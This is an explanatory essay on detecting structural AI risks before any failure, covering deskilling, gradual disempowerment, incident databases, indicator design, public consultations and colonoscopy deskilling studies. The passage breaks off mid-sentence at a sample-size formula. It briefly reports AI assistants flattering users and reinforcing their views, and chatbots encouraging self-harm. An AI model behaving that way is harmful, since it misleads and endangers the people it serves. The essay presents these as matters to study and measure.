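# Detecting Structural Risks from AI Before Anything Fails

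## What structural risk is, and why counting failures does not reveal it

Structural risks from artificial intelligence (AI) arise from incentives and interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems. Correcting one person or system would not remove them, and harm can build up while every system works as its makers intended. This makes them hard to detect early, because most ways of monitoring AI start from a failure.

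Suppose a public agency that decides disability benefit claims buys an AI tool that reads each file and recommends a decision. Because the tool is accurate and every decision passes review, caseworkers stop working through files from scratch. Managers train new staff to use the tool but don't teach them the rules behind it, and experienced staff retire. After five years, the agency's records contain no failures, but nobody there could decide a difficult claim alone or explain why the tool might be wrong about one.

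The agency is invented, but something similar has happened at a real firm. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied an accounting firm that had relied for years on software with automated functions. When the firm switched to a less automated product, its accountants could no longer carry out one accounting process, so the firm lost that ability too. Reliance on the software had made both the staff and the organisation as a whole complacent. People lost track of what the software was doing, practised less and checked its output less. The researchers warn that workers and managers can both fail to notice such erosion. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) call the deskilling at an IT service firm "latent" because it became apparent only after the firm discontinued an automated system. Each paper covers a single case, and the 2023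 study's definition of "cognitive automation" includes rule-based software as well as machine learning. The cases show that the mechanism exists, but not how common it is with AI.

### Two definitions

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) set out the structural perspective at a time when most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse (someone uses a system to do harm) and accidents (a system behaves in ways nobody intended). Sorting risks this way draws attention to the culprit or malfunction at the last step before the harm, but the causal chain is often much longer. The paper's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Nobody misused the trains and they ran as they should, but interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. On one prominent reading, this helped to bring about the war and widen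 it, though historians still argue over how much the railways mattered.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many such situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking which skier set it off.

AI can change the situations in which people make decisions. If better data processing let one state track another's nuclear submarines, even a defensive government might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI weapons. Existing pressures also shape how people build AI. In Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in 2018, the car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision. But engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car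 look bad next to its competitors, at a time when Uber's new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

Google DeepMind's plan for handling severe risks from artificial general intelligence, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), lists structural risks alongside misuse, mistakes and misalignment (a system knowingly acting against its developer's intent). It defines structural risks as harms that arise from the dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems. A harm counts only if it would still have happened had any one person acted differently, or had any one system been better aligned or more tightly controlled. The paper adds that no human or AI intends the harm, and that its causes develop over long enough periods that in principle there is plenty of time to counteract it. It leaves structural risks out of scope,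 partly because the remedies often require new norms or institutions, which a developer can hardly create alone.

Applied strictly, the test does not count the harm at the disability agency as structural, because one stubborn director could have prevented it by keeping a dozen people deciding claims by hand. The harm looks structural only when the analyst also considers why so few directors would do that: the budget rewards savings, the reviewers find no errors, and the neighbouring agency has already cut its training. The result therefore depends on how much of the director's situation the analyst includes, and anyone applying the test should state what they included.

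Many harms fit the definition, and three of them make good cases for detection. The first is lost institutional competence, which the agency illustrates and which is one of several ways AI can weaken an institution. The second is concentrated power, where a few people or organisations control AI or the decisions that depend on it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes both among risks that "don't require any single AI system to behave badly". The third is faster decisions, which leave people too little time for review. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the defence policymaker Bob Work, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Although such a decision may take milliseconds, the drift towards delegating it can take years, which could give someone time to detect the drift early.

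### Gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the reasoning from single organisations to whole societies. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. The paper starts from the premise that these systems serve human interests fairly well, but that nothing guarantees they will continue to. People keep the systems aligned with those interests explicitly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because economies and states cannot run without human work and thought.

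AI that replaces people weakens both kinds of influence. Strikes lose force when employers can use machines instead. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Competition drives the change, since firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind firms that do not. The problem then spreads from the economy to politics, because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to shape policy and public opinion, which brings them more profit. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end with humans permanently unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to stop it.

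This argument is a chain of plausible steps, and its figures describe the starting point rather than any change. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), and labour's share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. The most useful part for detection is its account of what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people remain wealthy in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks. GDP would look excellent throughout, but labour's share of it would fall.

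*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two routes to a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. On the decisive route, a single AI system that surpasses human intelligence causes an abrupt disaster that spreads rapidly through every connected part of society. On the accumulative route, many AI systems cause smaller, local disruptions that interact and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. As an example, Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and economic instability have been building for years. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

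The two papers call for different measurements. Kasirzadeh's accumulative route ends when a trigger causes a collapse, so an observer would want to measure how well institutions recover from small shocks. Gradual disempowerment needs no trigger and may never involve a sudden crisis, so an observer would want to measure how far outcomes still depend on people.

Some object that nobody could track so many small disruptions, but Kasirzadeh argues that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. The proposal is a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. This argument shows why monitoring would be valuable but not that it would work, and Kasirzadeh leaves the setting of critical thresholds to others. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, groups them with scenarios that assume uninterrupted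 progress in AI. Early detection can proceed without settling that dispute, since even ordinary software caused the accounting firm to lose its skill.

### Why incident counts, evaluations and audits miss it

Public records of AI harm are usually incident databases, which collect reports, mostly from the news, of times when an AI system did damage or nearly did. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from two of these databases. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and one adds that it must be sudden, so harms that accumulate without such an event, such as a loss of critical thinking, are unlikely to appear. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives the same warning about emotional dependency and subtle persuasion.

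*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its scope. The disability agency's loss would fail the first filter. Slow, diffuse harm is the least likely to pass all six, and analysts may then mistake a lack of records for a lack of harm. Widening the definition of an incident helps only a little. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, accepts a "series of events" as an incident, but it too relies mainly on news articles.

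Even when harms are recorded, a rising count is hard to interpret because it could reflect greater willingness to report, more AI use or more frequent harm per use. Mengesha and colleagues searched one database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of harms behind those entries rose from two to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from three composite entries, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. They propose estimating harm and exposure separately and tracking the ratio. This is a sound approach, but only for harms that can be counted, and they acknowledge that it "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms".

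Reporting laws cover less than the databases do. Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific reporting duties only in the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York, and all of these duties apply to serious incidents or catastrophic events.

Model evaluations, in which testers set a system tasks and score its outputs, miss structural risks for a different reason. Misalignment is a property of the model, so Shah and colleagues think examining the model is enough to assess it, at least for specific inputs. Assessing structural risks requires looking at the broader setting in which people use the system. Testers could spend a month on the agency's tool and learn nothing about the agency's caseworkers. An audit of a single system may cover more of the setting, but auditors typically look for wrong answers or broken rules, and they would find neither at the agency.

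*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations for patterns of disempowerment in the everyday use of language models, but distinguishes these from the more permanent and pervasive disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The two would connect if teams of humans and AI produced work at odds with human values and still outcompeted people working alone. Researchers can't tell from conversation logs whether that is happening, because it depends on who wins in the market.

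Failure records still have some value. Investigators of the Uber crash had a specific event to start from, and they kept asking questions until they found the incentives behind it.

### Does the category have an edge?

If incentives contributed to the Uber crash, they may contribute to almost every harm from AI. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, believes that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, as with climate change. Krueger argues that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit, and neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes that. Krueger intends this as a case for structural thinking, but it also gives critics their best argument, which is that a category that covers nearly every risk has no clear boundary.

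In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, observed that people readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas the word "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when the incentives push them to be less careful.

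The main defence of the concept gives up the boundary between structural risk and other kinds of risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this reading it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk and how far changing them would reduce it. Shah and colleagues likewise say that their four areas overlap and leave gaps. In a later comment, however, the post's author doubted that the abstraction helps much, and thought it mostly enough to remember that things go wrong through malice, incompetence and incentives, often all at once.

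The weaker reading is better for detection. People can measure movement along a stated causal pathway, the chain of steps by which they think AI use leads to a given harm, but nobody can measure "structural risk" as a single quantity.

### Indicators, leading indicators and baselines

At the agency, the pathway is roughly that the tool takes over routine files, so caseworkers decide fewer by hand and new staff never learn how. The veterans then leave, and nobody remains who could challenge a recommendation. An indicator is a quantity that someone measures repeatedly because they think it reveals movement along such a pathway. One example would be the share of caseworkers who can decide a test file correctly with the tool off.

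A leading indicator changes before the harm occurs, early enough for people to act. The number of files that each trainee works through by hand could fall years before the last expert retires. The backlog after the tool breaks down is also an indicator, but it appears too late to prevent the harm. Early signals are less reliable, because linking them to the harm takes more assumptions. For example, trainees who handle fewer files might learn the rules some other way.

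*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar case about armed forces, where small decreases in human control might go unnoticed until people have already ceded authority. It suggests that repeated measurements might reveal this loss of control before the worst effects, once researchers have formally defined what they are looking for.

A baseline is the value of an indicator before AI was in use, or in a comparable group without it. If 22 of the agency's 40 caseworkers pass the test in year five, that number can't be interpreted alone. If 36 passed before the tool arrived, the agency has lost a great deal, but if 23 did, the pass rate was already low and has barely changed. Even a fall from 36 might come from a hiring freeze or more complicated rules, so a similar agency without the tool makes a useful comparison. Both kinds of baseline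 can be measured only for a limited time. Once every agency has adopted the tool, no group without it is left to test, and staff who compare each year only with the one before can come to accept a long series of small losses, a pattern similar to what sociologists call the normalisation of deviance.

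## Choosing what to measure

It is tempting to start from data that already exist, such as how many firms have bought AI tools, and then look for a harm that the data might reflect. Starting from the harm is safer, because the analyst then has to explain why a given number should bear on it. The work takes six steps:

1. Name the harm, including who would suffer it and what they would lose.
2. Draw the causal pathway from AI use to that harm, treating each step as a claim that could be false.
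3. Mark the steps that people could observe well before the harm.
4. Pick an indicator for each of those steps.
5. Record a baseline.
6. Write down, before collecting new data, what reading would count against the pathway.

The last step, committing to a prediction, is the easiest to skip. Someone who already fears a harm can take almost any number as confirmation. If the disability agency's caseworkers start rejecting fewer of the tool's recommendations, that person can conclude that they have grown complacent, and if they start rejecting more, that the tool is getting worse. Committing to a prediction first makes it harder to reason this way.

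### Deciding which harm comes first

No organisation can monitor every possible harm, and expert opinion is one way to choose which to monitor. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity of only those they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once assuming that nobody adds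 new safeguards against AI risks, and again assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Every expert could also pick up to three risks that worried them most.

Power centralisation ranked fourth for severity, with a mean of 3.47 out of 5, and second among the top concerns, chosen by 23.5 per cent of experts. On average, the experts who rated it estimated an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new safeguards and 11 per cent with them. Loss of human agency, the category closest to gradual disempowerment, was outside the top five on both lists.

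That is weak evidence that lost agency matters less. The five highest severity scores are between 3.44 and 3.49, so even their order means little. The study covered only the next five years, which favours sudden harms over slow ones, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture the severity thresholds for security harms than for gradual social changes. One participant who chose loss of agency as a top concern thought those five years might be the only chance to avoid the worst outcomes. Severity scores leave this out because they depend on when the harm arrives, not on when people can still prevent it.

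The percentages also need care because they are averages of personal estimates by people who study AI risks and may worry about them more than most, and 79 per cent of the sample came from Europe or North America. One participant, explaining a rating for cyberattacks, gave the catastrophic threshold as $20 billion, a fifth of the figure in the survey's scale. The study shows that informed people take concentrated power seriously enough to justify monitoring it, and the participants' written reasons are a useful source of possible pathways. It cannot establish that power is concentrating, and participants were not asked which measurements would reveal this.

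### Drawing the pathway

In its simplest form, a pathway consists of a hazard, an event and a consequence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) breaks each of six risks into these parts and draws a flowchart of the steps between them. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that humans lose autonomy. In the flowchart, capable AI becomes widely used, people lose the jobs that supported them, and they can no longer afford basic needs. Because most people want capable AI, Chin expects that much of the effort to manage this risk will have to come later in the chain, where society absorbs the technology.

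Chin's definition of gradual loss of control matches Kasirzadeh's accumulative route, but Chin's flowchart of the pathway leaves out the event that triggers the collapse. An analyst working from the definition would measure resilience to shocks, while one working from the flowchart would measure jobs and incomes. Neither would detect relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but stay wealthy. Chin offers the flowchart as one scenario among many and attaches no probabilities to it.

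*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024; revised 2025) sorts structural risks by what sets them off. Some start with social causes, as when competition pushes a developer to release a model before testing it properly. Others start with the AI system itself, as when better tracking of hidden nuclear weapons undermines deterrence. The rest are harmful feedback loops. In one such loop, companies race each other and cut corners on safety, governments invest more in AI for fear of falling behind their rivals, and the extra money speeds up the companies' race.

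Kilian concedes that this is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", since each kind of cause leads to the others. Sorting the causes still helps with measurement. When the cause is social, an analyst can start measuring before any AI is deployed. When the cause lies in the AI system, the analyst can compare places that use the system with places that do not. Measuring a feedback loop requires an indicator on each side, because a rise in company spending alone would not show that government spending was driving it.

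Kilian also draws a causal loop diagram. A plus sign on an arrow means that more of one thing leads to more of another, and a minus sign means that it leads to less. For example, disinformation reduces trust in the information environment, so that arrow has a minus sign. If low trust makes disinformation easier to spread, the arrow back also has a minus sign. A loop with an even number of minus signs reinforces itself, and a loop with an odd number dampens change. Kilian marks two loops, one for the information environment and one for unequal power, and both reinforce themselves.

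*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) offers more specific pathways for an analyst concerned with a particular institution. It treats governing institutions as loops with three stages. At the input stage, people send in demands and information by voting, commenting, suing or protesting. At the processing stage, the institution weighs these and decides. At the feedback stage, it explains its decisions in a form people can understand, challenge and use next time. The loop works only while the stages stay connected, and the paper describes seven ways AI could weaken them.

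| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Would better-aligned models help? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Many people rely on a few similar models, so the range of arguments in public narrows | Current alignment training is part of the cause |
| Belief reinforcement | Assistants that remember and please their users harden the views those users already hold | Partly, if training rewarded flattery less |
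| Congested bureaucracy | People can produce submissions faster than staff can read them | No |
| Epistemic flood | Plausible content costs less to produce than to check and correct | Only at the margin |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct or contest decisions, because AI explanations are unreliable, volumes are too high and vendors restrict access | Partly |
| Normative centralisation | Governments that buy AI also import its developer's values | No, because the model is behaving as its developer intended |
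| Power concentration | Institutions come to depend less on citizens and more on AI suppliers | No |

Where better alignment would not help (see the right-hand column), testing the model reveals little, so the analyst has to measure the institution instead. One failure mode can also hide another. Homogenisation makes people's arguments more alike while reinforcement drives their beliefs apart, so a single measure of "diversity of opinion" might stay flat while both were happening. An analyst would do better to track the variety of arguments in published text and, separately, how often people in a repeated survey change their minds.

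The evidence for the seven is uneven. For homogenisation, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's own stated views. For power concentration, they reason largely by analogy with oil-rich states, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less accountable. Congestion can happen without advanced technology. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local offices with requests for public records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections.

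The two papers even differ over one of the best-known pathways. Kilian's main example of a cause within AI systems is the social media algorithm that pushes users towards extreme content, and the argument rests partly on what is "widely believed". Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues read the research as showing that fears about filter bubbles are overstated and that algorithms have had minimal effects compared with other factors. An arrow in a diagram can look the same whether it is based on a controlled experiment or on common opinion, so it helps to write the evidence beside each one.

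### Adoption is not disempowerment

An indicator is valid if it measures what the analyst thinks it measures. Many available figures on AI are not valid measures of disempowerment, because they measure how much people use AI rather than how that use affects them.

Kilian proposes an index of structural risk with four dimensions: how fast AI spreads, how far companies and armed forces integrate it, whether AI policy is getting better or worse, and how dependent people and organisations have become. The analyst converts every measure to a common scale, such as 1 to 100, and combines them into a total. Kilian intends the index to track the forces behind structural risks rather than any specific risk. Much of the data already exists in sources such as Stanford University's AI Index. But even the dependence dimension relies partly on demand for AI and the spread of automation, so a hospital system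 where AI gave doctors more time to think could score as badly as one where doctors had stopped thinking for themselves. One measure of military integration draws on press reports, which also increase when journalists become more interested in the subject.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, makes the general objection that if everyone uses AI to write all of their code, they have not necessarily lost power in any important sense. Many of them will be glad of the help. The post suggests that it is hard to find adoption figures that clearly track disempowerment, and proposes combining adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job.

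The author also proposes more direct tests, such as whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision is empowered, whereas someone who prompts an image generator is closer to a curator. At the disability agency, an analyst could show caseworkers some case files, ask what the tool will recommend for each and why, then run the tool to see how often they were right.

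Asking people whether they feel disempowered takes fewer resources, but it will miss losses that nobody has noticed, like the one at the accounting firm. A third option is to test for rubber-stamping by sending reviewers examples they ought to flag. One commenter on the post liked this but warned that it would mostly catch the failures testers expect. It might miss a reviewer who spots a problem but keeps quiet for fear of liability, or an organisation that responds too slowly to a correct warning.

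The post also mentions formal definitions of power, which roughly measure how well an agent could achieve many different goals from its current position. These can mislead as well. By these definitions, someone holding a remote control for the whole universe has enormous power, but that person is not particularly empowered without knowing what the buttons do.

The post reports no trials of these tests. Unlike adoption figures, they could reveal differences between two groups of people who use AI equally often.

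### Allowing for people who push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that accounts of gradual catastrophe leave out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. Jedlička says the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that reinforces risks but none that would hold them back. The societies they describe therefore slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, which Jedlička finds implausible given the historical record.

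Jedlička names several missing mechanisms. Movements form for and against a technology. Countries adopt it at different speeds, and early choices can lock in later ones. Some people grow attached to AI, while others resist being pushed into using it. People also act on their interpretation of events, even when it is wrong. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the expectation of extremely capable AI could cause upheaval before any such system exists. Jedlička calls this kind of break a "social singularity".

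Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had already answered a related view, that societies will adapt without intervention. They accept that institutions adjusted to the printing press and the internet, but argue that institutions may have only years to adjust to AI, rather than the decades they had with earlier technologies. They add that AI may also weaken the institutions that would have to adjust. Their reply depends on AI having that effect, and it does not address Jedlička's point that conflict could send events in an entirely different direction.

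A better answer follows from Kulveit and colleagues' account of why strikes and votes lose their force. If they are right, opposition would fail late in the process, but people might still organise earlier, while they have leverage. In at least one case they did. When deepfake advertisements impersonating public figures spread in Taiwan, 447 randomly selected citizens met online to discuss what to do. A law followed, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that impersonation advertisements fell by 94 per cent within a year. But those advertisements were easy to see, and a slow loss of influence gives people much less to organise against.

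An analyst can account for the critique without deciding who is right about the future. The pathway should include the points where people might resist or adapt, with an indicator for each, such as the number of court challenges to automated decisions. The analyst should also state in advance what the data would look like if resistance works and prevents the feared harm.

### The six steps applied to public comments

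Many public agencies publish a draft rule and invite comments before making it final. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagine a comment process with identity checks so strong that hardly anyone can pose as many people. AI could still damage this process. Officials often treat a coherent, well-argued comment as a sign that the writer made an effort and cares about the outcome. Once anyone can produce such a comment in a minute, it is no longer good evidence of either, even if every comment is honest and admissible.

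Suppose a hypothetical aviation regulator is about to consult residents on night flights. It last did so in 2019, before people commonly used AI to write. The harm to watch for is that officials can no longer tell from the comments who is badly affected, so their decisions stop responding to those people. The harm shouldn't be defined as "too many AI-written comments", because AI could also help a resident who can't sleep and writes poorly to make a good case.

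In the feared pathway, AI makes polished comments easy to produce, and people with a mild interest start sending comments that look like those from people under the flight path. Officials keep favouring polish, so the attention they give a comment no longer reflects how badly its writer is affected. Residents eventually notice that careful comments make no difference and stop writing them. All of Kilian's kinds of cause are present. Officials used polish as a shortcut before AI arrived, AI made polish easy, and a loop forms if residents who used to write for themselves now need AI to compete. The pathway also needs an arrow for adaptation, since officials might notice the problem and start looking for something else, such as specific local detail.

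An early warning has to come before residents give up. Two indicators cover the earlier steps, which are visible within a single consultation. An analyst estimates each commenter's exposure to aircraft noise from their address, and has readers score a mix of old and new comments for polish without knowing the dates. The first indicator is the correlation between polish and exposure, where 1 means they rise together perfectly and 0 means they have no such relationship. The second is the correlation between exposure and official attention, which the analyst judges by how fully the regulator's published response dealt with each comment.

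Exposure is an imperfect measure of how much people care, since someone who lives far away may feel strongly about night flights. The analyst could therefore interview a sample of commenters, ask how long they spent on their comments, and have them explain their arguments without notes. The analyst should also ask about AI use, but only as background, because the answers measure adoption. Software that claims to detect AI-written text is a poor substitute for asking, since even light editing of the text makes it less reliable.

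The 2019 archive provides a baseline, which is needed because polish was never a perfect guide and participation has long favoured organised groups with money. If both correlations were 0.40 in 2019, a new reading of 0.30 would be weak evidence of a change, because with 300 comments from each year, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.1. A reading of 0.10 would be hard to explain by chance, but it might have a cause other than AI, such as a national campaign that drew in distant commenters. Public hearings on the same proposal would be a useful comparison, because people there have to speak for themselves.

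Before the new consultation opens, the regulator writes down what each combination of results would mean.

| Does polish still track exposure? | Does official attention still track exposure? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The pathway is not operating here, however many people use AI |
| No | Yes | Polish has lost its meaning, but officials have adapted |
| No | No | The results fit the feared pathway |
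| Yes | No | Something else is wrong, such as a cut in staff |

The regulator could also commit to no longer treating this pathway as a current concern if the correlation between exposure and attention stays above 0.30 for three consultations in a row while more than half of commenters report using AI.

It must also decide how much of its method to publish. Jedlička points out that economic indices can help create the reality they are supposed to measure, and an indicator like this one could have a similar effect. Once residents learn that officials look for local detail, they can ask their AI tools to add some.

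## Testing whether people and institutions are losing competence

The basic test of competence is to take the AI away, give people the kind of work they normally do with it, and compare their unassisted performance with a baseline. Measuring their work with AI can't replace this test, because that work can improve while their own skill declines. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, makes this point about usage data from AI assistants, which cover millions of conversations and show what people produced with AI, but not whether they could later produce it alone. Experiments can measure that, but usually on no more than about a thousand people.

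At the disability agency, a manager could give every caseworker 20 closed files with the tool off, then compare their decisions with those of a panel of senior staff. Because the files are closed, wrong answers don't harm claimants. The test is fairly easy to run, but the meaning of the score depends on what the manager compares it with.

| Design | What it compares | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
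| Before and after | The same people's unassisted work before AI arrived and after they have used it for a while | Anything else that changed in the meantime, such as the mix of cases |
| Parallel groups | People or sites with AI and similar ones without it | The groups may have differed from the start, unless chance decided who got the AI |
| Random AI-free days | Work on days when the tool is on and days when it is off | Without a baseline from before adoption, the gap shows how much the tool helps now, not what people have lost |
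| Drill | A whole office working without its tools, against a target or an earlier drill | Staff prepare if they know the date, and one day reveals little about a long outage |

Combining designs removes some of these weaknesses. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a US study that compared 42 randomly selected veterans' health facilities that had an AI device with 97 that did not, and found that the device improved detection. If the 42 facilities turned the device off for a month, researchers could use the same comparison to test whether doctors there had lost any skill.

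Raters can grade work that has no simple score. In a registered trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, junior and expert lawyers draft and critique parts of patents with and without AI, then do so again three months later. Two raters grade each piece without knowing how the lawyer produced it.

### Two colonoscopy studies that disagree

Colonoscopy suits this kind of test because clinics already measure doctors' performance by their adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. AI tools for colonoscopy mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen during the examination.

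*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021, and it then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. This let the researchers compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from −10.5 to −1.6 percentage points, so the data are compatible with either a small loss or a very large one.

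On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients (186 of 734). Someone with only the later data would conclude that AI adds about three percentage points. Compared with the earlier baseline, though, doctors using AI seem to have done no better than they once did alone. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison groups had already lost some skill.

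But both later rates would also be low if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. The centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37 per cent of the patients had been referred. They also had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that withdrawal time could significantly affect detection, and doctors may have hurried to fit in the extra examinations.

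Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline. One Japanese centre put AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room from January 2021 to December 2023. The researchers analysed 4,712 patients, half from each kind of room, after matching them on similar characteristics. They tracked detection with cumulative-sum charts, which add up departures from an expected rate case by case. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25 per cent kept up a higher rate, and the others showed no significant change.

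The same doctors worked in the rooms with AI and the rooms without it, so although the study resembles a parallel-group study, it had no group of doctors who never used AI. It therefore cannot show how the doctors' skills would have developed without AI. Ordinary improvement with practice over the three years could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) raise this problem and suggest another explanation for the disagreement. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 31.9 per cent before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. Among the six experienced doctors, it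 stayed between 26.7 and 28.3 per cent. After adjustment, neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

When the researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the tool is removed. That would fit the Polish and Norwegian results but not the Japanese ones, since the doctors in Japan also kept using AI. A change in patients at the Polish centres would fit all three results. The studies cannot show which explanation is right. In their reply to letters about the paper, three of the Polish study's authors say they designed it to generate hypotheses rather than to reach definitive conclusions.

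### Whether the detection rate still means the same thing

All of this assumes that the adenoma detection rate measures the same thing before and after AI is introduced. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter by Henry and East published in February 2026, questions that assumption. They think the rate predicts later cancers because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. AI raises the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas that are already in view, and finding these may do little to prevent cancer. A doctor using AI could then score well without having looked carefully.

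Henry and East suggest that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. Their evidence comes from the Japanese study, where doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more high-grade adenomas (the more dangerous kind), and found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate.

*Reply to Henry and East*, the study team's response, says that the numbers were small and that the overall rate of advanced growths did not differ significantly (4.1 per cent with AI and 4.7 without). It argues that unmeasured differences between the patients are a likelier cause, because the cancers averaged about 20 millimetres across and AI mainly helps with small, subtle growths. It also suggests that doctors may have learned from the AI and carried that skill into the other rooms.

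The figures in the reply are inconsistent. It reports 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, and gives the rates as 4.6 and 3.0 per cent. In two groups of 2,356 patients each, those counts would be 3.4 and 3.1 per cent, which are nearly equal. The gap in invasive cancers, 31 against 16, is harder to dismiss, since chance would produce one that large only about three times in a hundred. Neither side claims to know whether AI-supported detection prevents cancer.

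AI may weaken the link between a familiar score and the ability it used to represent, so it helps to add a second measure that is closer to the harm. In colonoscopy, that could be the number of cancers diagnosed within a few years of a clear examination, although these take years to appear. Advanced adenomas can be counted sooner. In the Polish study, the number found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could easily have missed a modest change.

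### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a hospital wants to be able to detect a fall in the detection rate from 28 to 25 per cent. It accepts the usual 5 per cent risk of a false positive and wants 80 per cent power, meaning that if the fall is real, the study will detect it four times out of five. The standard formula for the number of cases in each period is

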